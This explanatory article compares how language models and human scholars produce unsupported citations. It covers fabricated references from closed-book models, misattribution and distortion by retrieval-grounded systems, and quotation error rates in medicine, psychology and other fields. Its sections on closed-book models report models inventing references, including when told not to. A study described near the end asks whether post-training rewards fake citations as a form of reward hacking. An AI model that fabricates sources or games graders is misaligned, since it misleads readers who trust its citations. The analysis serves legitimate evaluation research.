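# Does source grounding turn AI fabrication into misattribution and citation distortion?

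## What a citation asserts and how it can fail

A citation points readers to a source where they can check a statement. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now write citations too. A *closed-book model* answers and cites using only what it learned in training, and it often invents references. A *grounded model* writes its answer from retrieved documents or search results, usually with citations. Most of the sources it cites are real, but they may not contain the claims attributed to them.

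The question is whether grounding removes bad citations or mainly replaces invented sources with real ones that do not support what the model wrote. Human scholars misreport their sources too, so the answer also depends on how models compare with people.

### Five assertions in one reference

A writer who places a reference after a sentence vouches for five things:

1. The source exists.
2. The details in the reference (authors, title, year, link) lead to it.
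3. The source bears on the subject of the sentence.
4. It contains support for the claim.
5. The claim has kept its meaning on the way from the source into the sentence.

The order matters because a failure early in the list usually means the later items don't apply. For example, if the cited paper doesn't exist, there is no text to check against the claim.

In a hypothetical trial published in 2019, Okafor and Lindqvist randomly assigned 212 people over 65 to take a half-hour walk each evening or keep to their usual routine. The walkers fell asleep nine minutes sooner on average. A sound citation would read: "A half-hour evening walk helped people over 65 fall asleep nine minutes sooner on average (Okafor and Lindqvist, 2019)." The table shows how each part of this citation can go wrong.

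| What fails | Sentence and reference | What a reader finds | Name of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Same sentence (Lindqvist and Marsh, 2021) | Lindqvist and Marsh never wrote a paper together | Fabrication |
| Details | Same sentence (Okafor and Lindqvist, 2016) | The trial is real, but it came out in 2019 | Bibliographic error |
| Subject | Same sentence (Brandt, 2015) | A real study of hearing loss | Misattribution |
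| Support | Same sentence (Reyes, 2018) | A real survey of sleep in old age, with nothing about walking | Misattribution |
| Meaning | "An evening walk cures insomnia (Okafor and Lindqvist, 2019)" | The real trial, with a much more modest result | Citation distortion |

*Fabrication* means citing a source that does not exist. A *bibliographic error* is a wrong detail in the reference to a real source. *Misattribution* means citing a real source that does not address the claim, even if it is on the same subject. *Citation distortion* means citing a real source that does address the claim, but changing the scope, strength, direction or figures of what it reports. In the example of the imaginary trial, leaving out "over 65" would widen the scope, and writing "nineteen minutes" would change a figure. An *unsupported citation* is either a misattribution or a citation distortion.

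Published papers contain examples of each. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Are Citations Wrong?*, sorted incorrect citations of existing papers into nine categories and collected natural examples. In one, researchers wrote that a human protein did not appear in the gut of certain laboratory mice, although the study they cited had found it there, most abundantly in the colon. Another citation gave the share of patients who died early or dropped out of care before HIV treatment as 32%, when the cited figure was 23%. In a third, researchers ran three focus groups and called that a number "recommended in recently published studies". The researchers they cited had only counted how many focus groups other studies used (the median was five, the range 1 to 96), and later protested that they had recommended nothing.

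Papers on organic materials in electronic devices have cited a study of why male moths sometimes avoid the scent of younger females. According to Liu and colleagues, a fault in the system that resolves DOIs, the permanent codes that identify papers, led thousands of unrelated studies to cite the moth paper. Because an identifier error can look like misattribution, a reader who finds an irrelevant source cannot always tell whether the identifier or the attribution failed first.

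Misattribution and distortion can also be hard to tell apart. If a writer credits Okafor and Lindqvist with showing that walks hasten sleep and improve memory, the trial supports one claim but provides no basis for the other. Liu and colleagues label such cases "partial evidence". They also have a label for swapped names, such as writing ChatGPT when the cited study used DeepSeek. This is closer to distortion, since the source does deal with the same procedure. Trained annotators disagree on some of these labels. On two small samples of 15 and 49 altered citations, two annotators' labels agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76 and 0.63 respectively, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement.

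Some evaluations of AI systems check citations in nearly the same sequence. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested *deep research agents*, grounded systems that run many searches on their own and write a long cited report. They applied three increasingly difficult checks to each citation: whether the link opens, whether the page is on the topic of the claim, and whether its content supports the specific facts. A citation fails the last check when the facts are contradicted, absent or uncertain, so the check finds unsupported citations but does not separate misattribution from distortion. A link can fail the first check because of a paywall, a timeout or a page that has been taken down, none of which shows that the model invented the source. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment research, has a separate category for links that are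 generic, changeable or inaccessible, so such cases do not have to be labelled "supported" or "hallucinated".

Later failures take more work to detect. A catalogue search is often enough to expose an invented paper, but detecting a distortion requires opening the source, finding the passage and comparing it with the sentence. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), a summary of research on legal AI tools, suggests that citing a real case that does not support the claim may do more harm than citing an invented one, because the real case looks authoritative and users may trust it too much.

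### Truth and support

Whether a claim is true and whether the cited source supports it are separate questions. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the claim that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. The claim is true whichever case is cited, but it is supported by *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 decision that established the right, and not by *Miranda v. Arizona*, a 1966 case about police questioning. A reader who already knows the law will see nothing wrong with the claim and has little reason to open the link.

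An answer can also be wrong even when it has a basis in the text of the source it cites. Lexis+ AI, a research tool from the legal publisher LexisNexis, answered a question about abortion law with the "undue burden" standard of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* and linked to a later, real case that described *Casey*. The answer was wrong because the Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022.

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) define a test of whether a passage supports a statement, deliberately leaving aside whether the statement is true. A statement *s* is attributable to the passage *P* that a system offers for it if an ordinary hearer would, with a chosen level of confidence, accept "According to *P*, *s*", with *s* read as of a given time. The statement must first make sense by itself, so an evaluator has to use context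 to expand "He was 25 years old" into "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out" before testing it. The reliability of *P* has to be measured separately.

Harrison's age also shows that standards differ on how much inference support allows. The passage in Rashkin and colleagues' example gives his date of birth and the album's release date, but not his age. They still accept the statement as attributable because a hearer can do the subtraction, and they also allow reasoning across several passages. Wikipedia's verifiability policy, as written, is stricter. A source "directly supports" material only if the information is explicitly present in it, and editors may not combine sources to advance a new conclusion. Two careful evaluators could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same citation, each by a defensible rule. The policy does distinguish truth from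 support, as Rashkin and colleagues do. An editor who is sure that something is true must still find a published source for it, a rule that an earlier version expressed as "verifiability, not truth".

Magesh and colleagues combine the two questions in a single hallucination rate. They count an answer as a hallucination if it is false or if it cites a source that does not support it, and they check citations only when the answer is correct. The rate therefore does not measure the share of citations that lack support.

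### How a closed-book model produces a reference

Developers train a language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. A closed-book model, which looks nothing up, writes a reference the same way it writes any other text. It generates a likely surname, then perhaps a co-author who fits the surname, a year, a title suited to the topic, a journal and an identifier. References follow rigid templates, and *GhostCite* (2026), a study of citation validity, says this is why models can imitate their form so easily.

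If many papers in the training data cite the same work, the most likely continuation may well be the correct reference. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) summarises earlier research in which accuracy rose with the logarithm of a paper's citation count. Among references to real papers, titles were the most accurate part and DOIs the least, and volume and page numbers were often wrong. This may be because a model can partly reconstruct a title from the paper's subject, but must have memorised a DOI, which is an arbitrary string.

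For less familiar work, the model assembles a reference from parts that each look plausible on their own. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) reports that manual inspection of such references found real venues paired with titles that never appeared there, author lists that combine surnames from the right field but match no paper, correctly formatted DOIs that lead nowhere, and titles that nearly paraphrase real ones.

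The near-paraphrased titles make it hard to tell fabrication from bibliographic error. A reference one word away from a real title could be a garbled version of it or an invention that happens to resemble it. Researchers use a matching rule to classify such references. *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026) classes a wrong author, year or page range as a metadata error if the reference still resolves to a real publication, and puts references that resolve to nothing in a different class. A looser rule would count fewer of the same references as fabricated.

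### How a grounded model produces cited text

Grounded systems differ in detail, but most go through five stages, which engineers group under the name retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

1. **Query.** The system turns the user's question into one or more search queries, often rewording it or splitting it into parts.
2. **Search.** A retrieval program compares the queries with a collection of documents or the web. It may match keywords, or it may compare numerical representations of meaning.
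3. **Selection.** The system ranks the results, discards some and keeps the passages that look most relevant.
4. **Writing.** The language model receives the question together with those passages and composes an answer.
5. **Attaching citations.** The model or another component links parts of the answer to sources.

*Attribution Techniques for Mitigating Hallucinated Information in RAG Systems* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds an optional step in which the system compares its draft with the retrieved passages and corrects it. Magesh and colleagues liken retrieval-augmented generation to an open-book exam. To answer when the Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*, a closed-book model has to recall the year, while a grounded model retrieves the case and can use the date given there.

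Google's documentation for its Gemini models gives the example of a user asking who won the 2024 European football championship. The model searches for "UEFA Euro 2024 winner" and writes two sentences from the results. The system returns them with two annotations, one linking characters 0 to 56 to a page on Al Jazeera's site and the other linking characters 57 to 124 to a page on UEFA's. Each annotation in the example consists of a web address, a title and the positions where the cited text begins and ends in the answer. It does not include the supporting passage from the page, so a reader who wants to check the sentence has to find that passage.

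Developers handle the last stage in different ways. Anthropic offers a feature in which Claude cites user-supplied documents for the claims it infers from them. Its Research agent has a lead agent that plans the work, subagents that search in parallel, and a separate subagent for citations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*. When citing is a separate step, the source attached to a sentence may not be the one the model relied on to write it. Researchers use the term *citation faithfulness* for whether the model did rely on the source it cites.

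Retrieval from a fixed collection rules out invented addresses if the system takes its links from that collection. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) adds that commercial systems may still generate web addresses from memory instead of copying them from pages they opened, so addresses can still be fabricated. Even a perfect guarantee against invented addresses would ensure only that the source exists and that the link leads to it. Retrieval also helps find sources on the right subject, because search engines select for relevance. Whether the source supports the claim, and whether the claim keeps its meaning, depends on how the model reads and writes.

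### One failure under several names

Several fields have studied unsupported citations separately, and their vocabularies overlap without matching.

| Field | Usual term | How the usage differs |
|---|---|---|
| Research on medical publishing | Quotation error | Covers paraphrase as well as verbatim quotation; "citation error" there means a wrong bibliographic detail |
| Research on legal AI tools | Misgrounded | Includes real authorities that do not govern the case at hand |
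| Wikipedia | Failed verification | Editors attach the tag to material that the cited source does not bear out |
| Evaluation of AI systems | Unsupported, ungrounded | Often means a departure from the supplied documents, whether or not those documents are any good |

"Ungrounded" is the most easily misunderstood of these words. Magesh and colleagues use it for a correct answer with no citation. Computer scientists call an answer grounded if it sticks to the documents the model received. They would therefore call an answer that faithfully reports a case from the wrong jurisdiction grounded, while lawyers would call it misgrounded.

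"Hallucination" is even vaguer, and companies have made use of the vagueness. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. Magesh and colleagues say this claim can be true only in the narrow sense that the links lead to real documents. They point out that a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* would be hallucination-free by that standard.

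Medical researchers also classify quotation errors by severity. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, call an error major when the citing paper seriously misrepresents the source and minor when the error does not invalidate the citing paper's claim. One of their examples of a major error is the statement that immediate memory span remains intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, with references to sources that never mentioned the syndrome. A minor one is "42 patients" where the original had 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The first example is a misattribution and the second a distortion, but severity is a separate scale, because a distortion can also be a major error, as when a citation reverses a finding.

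Baethge and Jergas also include *secondary quotation* in their totals. This means citing a paper for a finding it only repeats from an earlier one, such as citing a review article for the incidence of a disease that other researchers measured. They give three reasons why many researchers treat it as an error: readers do not find the claim in its original form, the credit goes to the wrong people, and secondary quotations are themselves often inaccurate. But the review article may contain the claim word for word, in which case the citation passes the "According to *P*" test. A medical total that includes secondary quotations therefore counts some citations as errors that an evaluator of grounded models would accept.

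## How often scholars' citations fail to support the claim

In medical journals, about one citation in six misreports its source in some way, and about one in twelve does so seriously. Baethge and Jergas calculated these averages from 46 studies in which researchers compared a total of 32,074 quotations, including paraphrases, with the works cited. The quotations date from 1984 to 2022, so people wrote nearly all of them without a chatbot's help. Baethge and Jergas suggest that their estimate may be among the last that AI has barely affected, which makes it a useful baseline for judging models.

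### How researchers check a citation

Researchers usually start with a few journals in their own specialty. They draw references at random from the articles' reference lists, find the sentences that cite each one, and compare those sentences with the cited work. In the better studies, two people judge each citation independently. Of the 28 studies reviewed in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), 25 drew references at random and 15 used at least two independent raters. The choice of journals is less rigorous. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) reports that only one of 15 studies selected its journals at random, and the rest picked journals that seemed representative.

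De Lacey, Record and Wade published what was probably the first study of this kind in the *British Medical Journal* in 1985. They checked 300 references and found errors in 15% of them, with 6.3% seriously misleading. They graded an error as serious if the quotation was "seriously misrepresenting or bearing no resemblance to the original source", as with the claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome. The lesser grade covered quotations that could mislead but left the source's meaning largely intact, such as the miscounted abscess patients.

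Later researchers kept roughly the same two grades, now usually called major and minor errors. Mogull collected examples of both. In one major error, researchers claimed that alcohol raises the risk of oesophageal cancer and cited an article about treatment that did not discuss causes. In another, researchers wrote that their human subjects had less lead in their blood than is usually associated with kidney failure, but they cited a study of rats in which kidney failure persisted after lead levels returned to normal. In a minor error, a paper stated that researchers had found no link between vitamin A in the blood and later cancer, but the cited study had looked only at breast cancer.

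Raters agree fairly well overall. Seven of the studies in Baethge and Jergas's collection reported a kappa, averaging 0.73 and ranging from 0.61 to 0.96. Raters agree much less on minor errors. In the only study that Jergas and Baethge found with separate figures for the two grades, kappa for minor errors was 0.26. Counts of major errors are therefore more reliable than counts of minor errors or totals.

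Raters also have to decide how literally to read a sentence. If a paper says that psychiatrists have long debated some question and cites several references, a strict rater would require a source that describes the long debate. In an earlier study of their own journal's field, Baethge and a colleague accepted references that were only examples of the debate, and Jergas and Baethge believe that most researchers have been similarly lenient.

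### The average and the spread

| Type of error in medical texts | Studies | Average rate | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any quotation error | 46 | 16.9% | 14.1–20.0% | 5–46% |
| Major | 36 | 8.0% | 6.4–10.0% | 2–26% |
| Minor | 36 | 7.8% | 5.7–10.5% | 1–38% |
| Secondary quotation | 18 | 5.3% | 3.3–8.5% | 1–36% |

These are the main results of Baethge and Jergas. The last three rates do not add up to the first because each is an average over a different set of studies. Some researchers also counted secondary quotations as minor errors.

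The confidence interval gives a plausible range for the average rate across studies, while the prediction interval gives one for the rate in a single new study. The prediction interval runs from one quotation in twenty to nearly one in two, so the average is a poor guide to any particular journal or specialty.

The prediction interval is wide because error rates vary greatly between studies. Before averaging, Baethge and Jergas converted each study's error rate *p* into log odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The average of 16.9% corresponds to log odds of −1.59, and the studies' underlying log odds vary around that value with a standard deviation of about 0.70. Two standard deviations below and above the average are −2.99 and −0.19, or error rates of about 5% and 45%. The published upper end is slightly higher because it also accounts for uncertainty in the average.

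Part of the spread probably reflects real differences between journals. Mogull compares two studies of orthopaedic journals that used similar sampling methods, and recalculates their error rates as 34.2% and 17.9%. But for the two journals that both studies covered, the original results nearly matched (22.8% and 20.0% for one journal, 15.8% and 16.2% for the other). The gap may have come from the journals they did not share.

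A journal's prestige is a weak predictor of how accurate its citations are. Baethge and Jergas found a correlation of −0.25 between error rates and impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles. Journals with higher impact factors had slightly fewer errors, but impact factor accounted for less than a tenth of the variation. Fourteen studies found no association between the error rate and the length of the reference list, while two did find an association.

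Baethge and Jergas also found no improvement over time, although researchers have publicised the problem for forty years. The estimated change in log odds was −0.002 a year, with a confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.02. That interval does not rule out a moderate trend. Starting from 17%, its ends would mean a fall to about 13% or a rise to about 20% over ten years.

### Errors per reference and errors per quotation

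Ten years earlier, Baethge and Jergas had put the total error rate at 25.4%. The drop to 16.9% comes almost entirely from a change in how they counted. When they applied their new method to the 28 studies from the earlier review, the error rate was 17.0%.

The difference comes from the denominator. A reference list names each work once, but the article may cite that work several times. Most researchers sampled references and divided the number of faulty quotations by the number of references. With 25 errors in 100 references, this gives 25%. But in the studies that reported the number of both references and quotations, authors cited each reference 1.56 times on average. At that rate, 100 references would correspond to 156 quotations, and 25 errors in 156 quotations is 16%.

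Mogull had made the same correction in 2017. The 15 studies in that review recorded 804 errors in 3,337 references, or 24.1 per 100 references. Four of the studies counted both references and quotations, with an average of 1.66 quotations per reference, and Mogull used this ratio to estimate the number of quotations in studies that had not reported it. The total came to about 5,535 quotations, which gave an error rate of 14.5% (confidence interval 10.5% to 18.6%). The ratio varies from 1.37 in a study of anatomy journals to 1.99 in one of the orthopaedic studies, and one reference in a dermatology article had 13 quotations.

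| Review | Studies | Errors divided by | Secondary quotations | Total errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jergas and Baethge, 2015 | 28 | Mostly references | Counted in many studies | 25.4% | 11.9% |
| Mogull, 2017 | 15 | Quotations, often estimated | Left out where possible | 14.5% | About 9.4% |
| Baethge and Jergas, 2025 | 46 | Quotations, often estimated | Counted in many studies | 16.9% | 8.0% |

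Mogull reports major errors as 64.8% of all errors, which works out at about 9.4% of quotations.

The correction is exact only if the researchers checked all 156 quotations and recorded every error. Otherwise, it can go too far. If they checked only the first quotation of each reference and found 25 errors, the rate is 25%, because they didn't check the other 56 quotations. If they checked all 156 but recorded only the worst error for each reference, then 25 references had at least one faulty quotation, and the number of faulty quotations may be higher.

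Among ten studies that reported errors per reference, Mogull found that four recorded the most serious error, one recorded the least serious, one used the first quotation, and four did not explain their choice. Mogull thought this selection might make the 14.5% error rate slightly too high. Recording only the worst error does raise the share of major errors, but counting at most one error per reference and dividing by all the quotations lowers the total rate.

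Baethge and Jergas's own figures support this. The average error rate was 12.7% in the 22 studies for which they had to estimate the number of quotations and 21.5% in the 24 for which they did not. Multiplying 12.7% by 1.56 undoes the correction and gives about 20%, which closes most of the gap. Baethge and Jergas consider their overall figure more likely too low than too high. Between one in seven and one in five quotations in medical journals is probably wrong in some way.

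Secondary quotation, or citing a paper that reports a finding second-hand instead of the original study, also affects the totals. Jergas and Baethge's total fell from 25.4% to 21.5% when they removed secondary quotations wherever the studies allowed it. Mogull kept them separate because citing the wrong paper for a fact does not make the fact wrong. Estimates of how often it happens vary, with 5.3% in Baethge and Jergas's 18 studies and 10.4% in the seven that Mogull could use. Rates in those seven ranged from 2.0% in one orthopaedic study to 24.9% in emergency medicine. Jergas and Baethge note that citing a review may even give readers a better picture where many original studies exist.

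### Beyond medicine

The best-known figure from outside medicine is also one in four. In *Quotation Errors in General Science Journals*, Smith and Cumberledge (2020) checked 250 randomly chosen citations, 50 from each of five prestigious journals including *Nature* and *Science*, and found 25% faulty.

About half of those faults are of a kind medical researchers do not usually count separately. According to Times Higher Education's *Quarter of citations in top journals ‘wrong or misleading’* (2020), 12.9% of all the citations were "impossible to substantiate", meaning that no outside source could have proved the statement. A typical example is a claim to have used the same methods as an earlier paper, which cannot show what the later researchers did. Cumberledge said that one crucial step might have changed without readers being able to tell. A further 8.5% of citations had no support in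 the source, and 3.6% had only partial support. Without the unprovable statements, the error rate is about 12%, below the medical average.

A larger check, *The problem of miscitation in psychological science* (Cobb, Crumly and colleagues, 2024), compared 3,347 claims in 89 articles from eight leading journals with the original findings. The researchers judged 81.2% of the claims accurate, while 9.3% left out important nuances and 9.5% completely mischaracterised the research. Accuracy did not vary with the number of authors or the first author's seniority.

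The study's supplement, *Additional Examples of Citation Coding Procedures Taken from Target Articles*, gives examples of both kinds of failure. One article stated that joint replacement is a risk factor for long-term opioid use. In the cited study of knee replacements, more than a third of the patients who had taken opioids before surgery were still taking them after six months, but only a small fraction of the other patients were. The coders marked the claim "somewhat accurate" because it did not mention this difference. Another article cited a study of 1,466 young Latinos as evidence for the "immigrant paradox", the idea that risky behaviour is more common in later generations of immigrants than in the first. The researchers who conducted that study had written that they found no evidence of it.

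Psychologists make similar mistakes when they write for judges. Marcus and colleagues examined the briefs that the American Psychological Association writes to inform courts about relevant research. They found that 7% of the citations completely misrepresented the research and another 20% omitted key qualifiers, according to the commentary *Why citation accuracy matters in psychological science* (2025).

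In *One in four citations in marine biology papers is inappropriate*, Todd, Guest and colleagues (2010) checked one random citation from each of 198 papers in 33 journals. The source clearly supported the statement in 75.8% of cases and did not support it at all in 6.0%. The rest, which the title also counts as inappropriate, were ambiguous or secondary citations. Jergas and Baethge report that an earlier study of 306 references in ecology gave much the same result.

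| Texts | Citations checked | No support, or misrepresented | Partial or ambiguous support | Other faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine (average of many studies) | 32,074 | 8.0% | 7.8% | 5.3% secondary |
| General science | 250 | 8.5% | 3.6% | 12.9% unprovable |
| Psychology | 3,347 | 9.5% | 9.3% | – |
| Marine biology | 198 | 6.0% | 10.6% | 7.6% secondary |
| Ecology | 306 | 7.2% | 11.1% | 5.6% secondary |

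The rates of serious failure range from 6.0% to 9.5%, a narrower spread than the headline totals suggest, even though each team decided for itself which faults were serious. The other two columns vary more and depend heavily on what the researchers chose to count.

A survey of cited authors found a similar rate. For *How do authors perceive the way their work is cited?*, Wakeling, Paramita and Pinfield (2025) sent researchers a paragraph from someone else's article that cited their work and asked whether the citation was sound. Of 2,648 respondents, 6.5% said their article was unrelated to the statement and 1.6% said it contradicted the statement, a total of 8.1%. Another 29.5% said their article only partially supported the statement. On a separate question, 16.6% disagreed that the citation was appropriate, and Wakeling and colleagues treat this as their quotation error rate.

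Authors know their own work better than any outside rater, but they can be oversensitive or forgiving when they judge citations of it. About a quarter of respondents (24.2%) said the citing article oversimplified their work, yet 43.7% of those people still considered the citation appropriate. Respondents approved of 83.2% of citations that concerned a central element of their article, but only 38.7% of those that concerned a background element.

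Wakeling and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between disciplines, with rates from 13.1% in the physical and environmental sciences to 20.4% in engineering and technology. They suggest that earlier studies may have varied because their methods differed. The survey is weak evidence for this explanation, since only 98 engineers and 156 social scientists and humanities scholars took part. Wakeling and colleagues sent 127,928 invitations, but only about 2% of recipients responded, probably because spam filters stopped many of them. People with a grievance may have been more likely to respond.

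*Cognitive biases and research miscitations* (2025) reports a far higher rate, 44.8%, from a systematic review of more than 1,400 papers. It proposes that even conscientious authors miscite because they confuse one source with another, remember only the gist of what they read, or are swayed by repetition. The most extreme results come from studies that track citations of a single publication. Wakeling and colleagues describe one in which 98% of indirect quotations of a commentary presented it as supporting the use of a scale for rating medical studies, when it argued against using the scale. Baethge and Jergas excluded such studies from their average because researchers may choose a publication to study after noticing that people misquote it.

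### What the counts leave out

These studies all start from existing citations, so they miss places where an author should have cited something and did not. Baethge and Jergas found no study that measured such omissions. Several researchers in Wakeling and colleagues' survey complained about them, especially when others claimed a discovery without mentioning earlier work. An author can also cite accurately but choose only studies that suit the argument.

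Most of the medical evidence concerns original research articles. Researchers have rarely examined review articles, editorials or reports published outside journals, although many readers rely on reviews to learn what a field has found. Raters often stop at the first error in a quotation. In the few studies that kept counting, faulty quotations contained 1.15 errors on average.

An accurate citation can still pass on a bad finding. The *BMJ* prints joke studies in its Christmas issue, and Jergas and Baethge mention a Danish analysis which found that one of them was cited as serious science a third of the time.

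Error rates are also a poor measure of harm. In a 2020 study of psychiatric articles, Baethge judged 21% of the wrong quotations to be highly important to the message of the citing paper, 74% to be of intermediate importance, and 5% to be negligible. But a wrong quotation does not necessarily make the citing paper's conclusion wrong, and Baethge and Jergas say there is little firm evidence about how such errors affect science.

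In their 2015 review, Jergas and Baethge subtracted references from the total if they were so faulty that raters could not trace the source, unless the original researchers had already done so. Their rates therefore cover only citations of works that someone managed to find, and an invented paper would not appear among the quotation errors.

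## What retrieval does to fabricated references

Reviewers of medical citations set aside references that nobody could trace. Closed-book models put references together from plausible parts instead of looking them up, so untraceable references are sometimes the majority of those they produce.

If references arise this way, a model should reproduce famous papers reliably and invent more where its training data are thin. *GhostCite* repeatedly asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science. The models kept returning the same real papers, while the invented ones mostly changed from run to run. The invented share also rose with the reference's date, from 28% of those dated 2000 to 99% of those dated 2025, a year with little coverage in the models' training data. Familiarity also matters within a field. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*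 had GPT-4o write literature reviews on three psychiatric disorders. The model invented 6% of the references on major depression but 28–29% of those on less familiar disorders, according to Naser's (2026) summary in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*.

### How often closed-book models invent references

The best-known early figures come from Walters and Wilder's *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023). In April 2023 they had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics, then searched for all 636 works in the bibliographies. GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 had invented 18%. Almost all the invented articles were attributed to real journals. Among references to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's had substantive errors, most often in dates and in volume, issue or page numbers.

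Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, tested models released between March 2023 and May 2026, all without web search. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked the models to supply it with an identifier. In 50 of the passages, the removed reference was itself fabricated. The models seldom repeated these fabricated references and usually made up different ones.

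A program searched four bibliographic indexes for each title. Topaz and colleagues called a reference verifiable if its title belonged to a real paper and an identifier led to that paper, a partial match if only the title was real, and fabricated if the title matched nothing. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% gave fabricated references, 30.9% gave verifiable ones and 12.0% gave partial matches. In the remaining 1.7%, the model declined to give a reference.

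Fabrication ranged from 10.2% of responses for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a small Mistral model. Opus 4.8's rate was low largely because it declined 52.1% of the requests, and it invented 21.3% of the references it did supply. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rarely declined, invented 13.0%. The five models released in 2026 had a combined fabrication rate of 35.3%.

Models that found a real paper often got its details wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave verifiable references about equally often (77.6% and 76.6% of responses), but Opus named the authors correctly in 78.7% of those responses and Sonnet in 28.7%. Across all the models, the journal and year of verifiable references were nearly always right, while the author list was right about half the time. The usual mistake was a correct first author followed by invented co-authors. No model got every field right in more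 than 54.6% of its responses.

Naser tested ten models on four academic fields and again found wide differences. All ten invented more references when the prompt asked for "recent and influential" works than when it asked for "seminal and foundational" ones, and the overall gap was 19 percentage points. Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, switched off browsing in three chatbots and asked for recent papers on intensive care for brain injury and stroke. They told the chatbots not to fabricate references, but Grok-4 invented half of its list.

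| Test | Models | Request | Invented references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | A short literature review | 55%, 18% |
| *GhostCite* (search off) | 13 | 10, 20 or 30 references on a field of computer science | 15–95% |
| Naser | 10 | References in four academic fields | 11–57% |
| Seifi and Seyfi | DeepSeek-V3, GPT-5.3, Grok-4 | Ten papers from 2020 or later | 8%, 27%, 50% |
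| Topaz and colleagues | 26 | One missing reference | 10–98% |

The ranges are so wide partly because the models differ in size and age, but the prompt also matters. The *GhostCite* prompt required an exact number of references and prohibited explanations and apologies, so a model that followed it could not indicate that it was unable to supply enough real papers. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, the share of GPT-4o's references that the researchers' program could confirm as real fell from 23.5% to 0.5% when the prompt combined several restrictions on what to cite.

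The way researchers handle doubtful cases also affects the rate. In nearly all conditions of that study, the program could neither confirm nor reject between 36% and 61% of references. The researchers checked 35 of these by hand and found that 16 were invented and 4 were real, but could not settle the other 15.

### Whether training rewards fake citations

Naser also asked the models about the same topics without requesting references, and none of the 3,030 answers contained a formal citation. The models in that test therefore fabricated references only when asked for sources, which raises the question of why they respond to such requests with invented references instead of "I don't know."

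One possible reason models invent sources is how developers train them. Developers begin with a *base model*, which has only learned to continue text, and then *post-train* it to be a useful assistant. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. Later stages reward answers that people or programs rate highly. If the raters like answers with sources but don't check the sources, training could reward the model for inventing them. This would be *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself.

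Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested this idea and registered the predictions and analysis plan before querying any model. Naboulsi asked twelve models 900 questions about US federal case law, scientific papers and medical research. A third of the questions called for well-known works, a third for real but obscure works, and a third for works that do not exist. The models came from three families, each with a base model and versions saved after successive stages of post-training.

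Each model answered every question under four conditions:

- the question alone
- the question with a request for at least two citations
- the question with a note that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation
- the question with a request for a long, thorough answer, without any mention of sources

Asking for citations raised the estimated share of answers with at least one invented citation from 34.2% to 73.7% in post-trained models, but lowered it from 9.0% to 0.8% in base models. Answer length does not explain the rise, because asking for a long answer produced a rate of only about 45% in post-trained models. Telling models they could be uncertain lowered the share of answers that cited anything from 67.7% to 31.9%.

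Base models had low rates because they rarely cited anything, often not even when the prompt asked for citations. Naboulsi then added three more models, including a base model from the Qwen family. That model's rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when the prompt asked for citations. In the larger group, the rate still rose for post-trained models.

Naboulsi had also predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most for obscure real works, where a model is unlikely to remember the right answer and has the strongest incentive to invent one. Fabrication on those questions rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after the last stage of post-training, but it rose about as steeply on questions about well-known works. Most of the increase was already present after supervised fine-tuning, which trains models by imitation rather than reward. This is some evidence against reward hacking as the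 main cause.

In another experiment, Naboulsi built a simple program that scored answers using only surface features of their citations, such as number and format. It scored the post-trained model's answer above the base model's in 86% of pairs, but in only 51.6%, close to chance, when both answers had the same number of citations. A grader that counted sources without opening them would therefore favour the models that fabricate more, but the experiment cannot show that any developer used such a grader.

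Naboulsi answers the title question with "possibly, but not proven". The study compared existing models, but showing that the reward causes fabrication would require changing the reward during training. Instruction-following alone could produce the same results, since a model that has learned to follow instructions will supply citations when asked, even if it has nothing to look up. The absolute rates are also uncertain, because an AI judge decided most of the cases and caught 78% of the invented citations in a check against one person's labels. All the models were open-weight, with 8 to 72 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the leading commercial models.

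### Citing from a fixed list

Retrieval gives a model that follows instructions real sources to cite. *OpenScholar* (2024) describes a system that answers scientific questions using papers retrieved from its own collection. Without retrieval, between 78% and 98% of the papers cited by models such as GPT-4o and Llama did not exist. The researchers did not see this problem in OpenScholar's answers.

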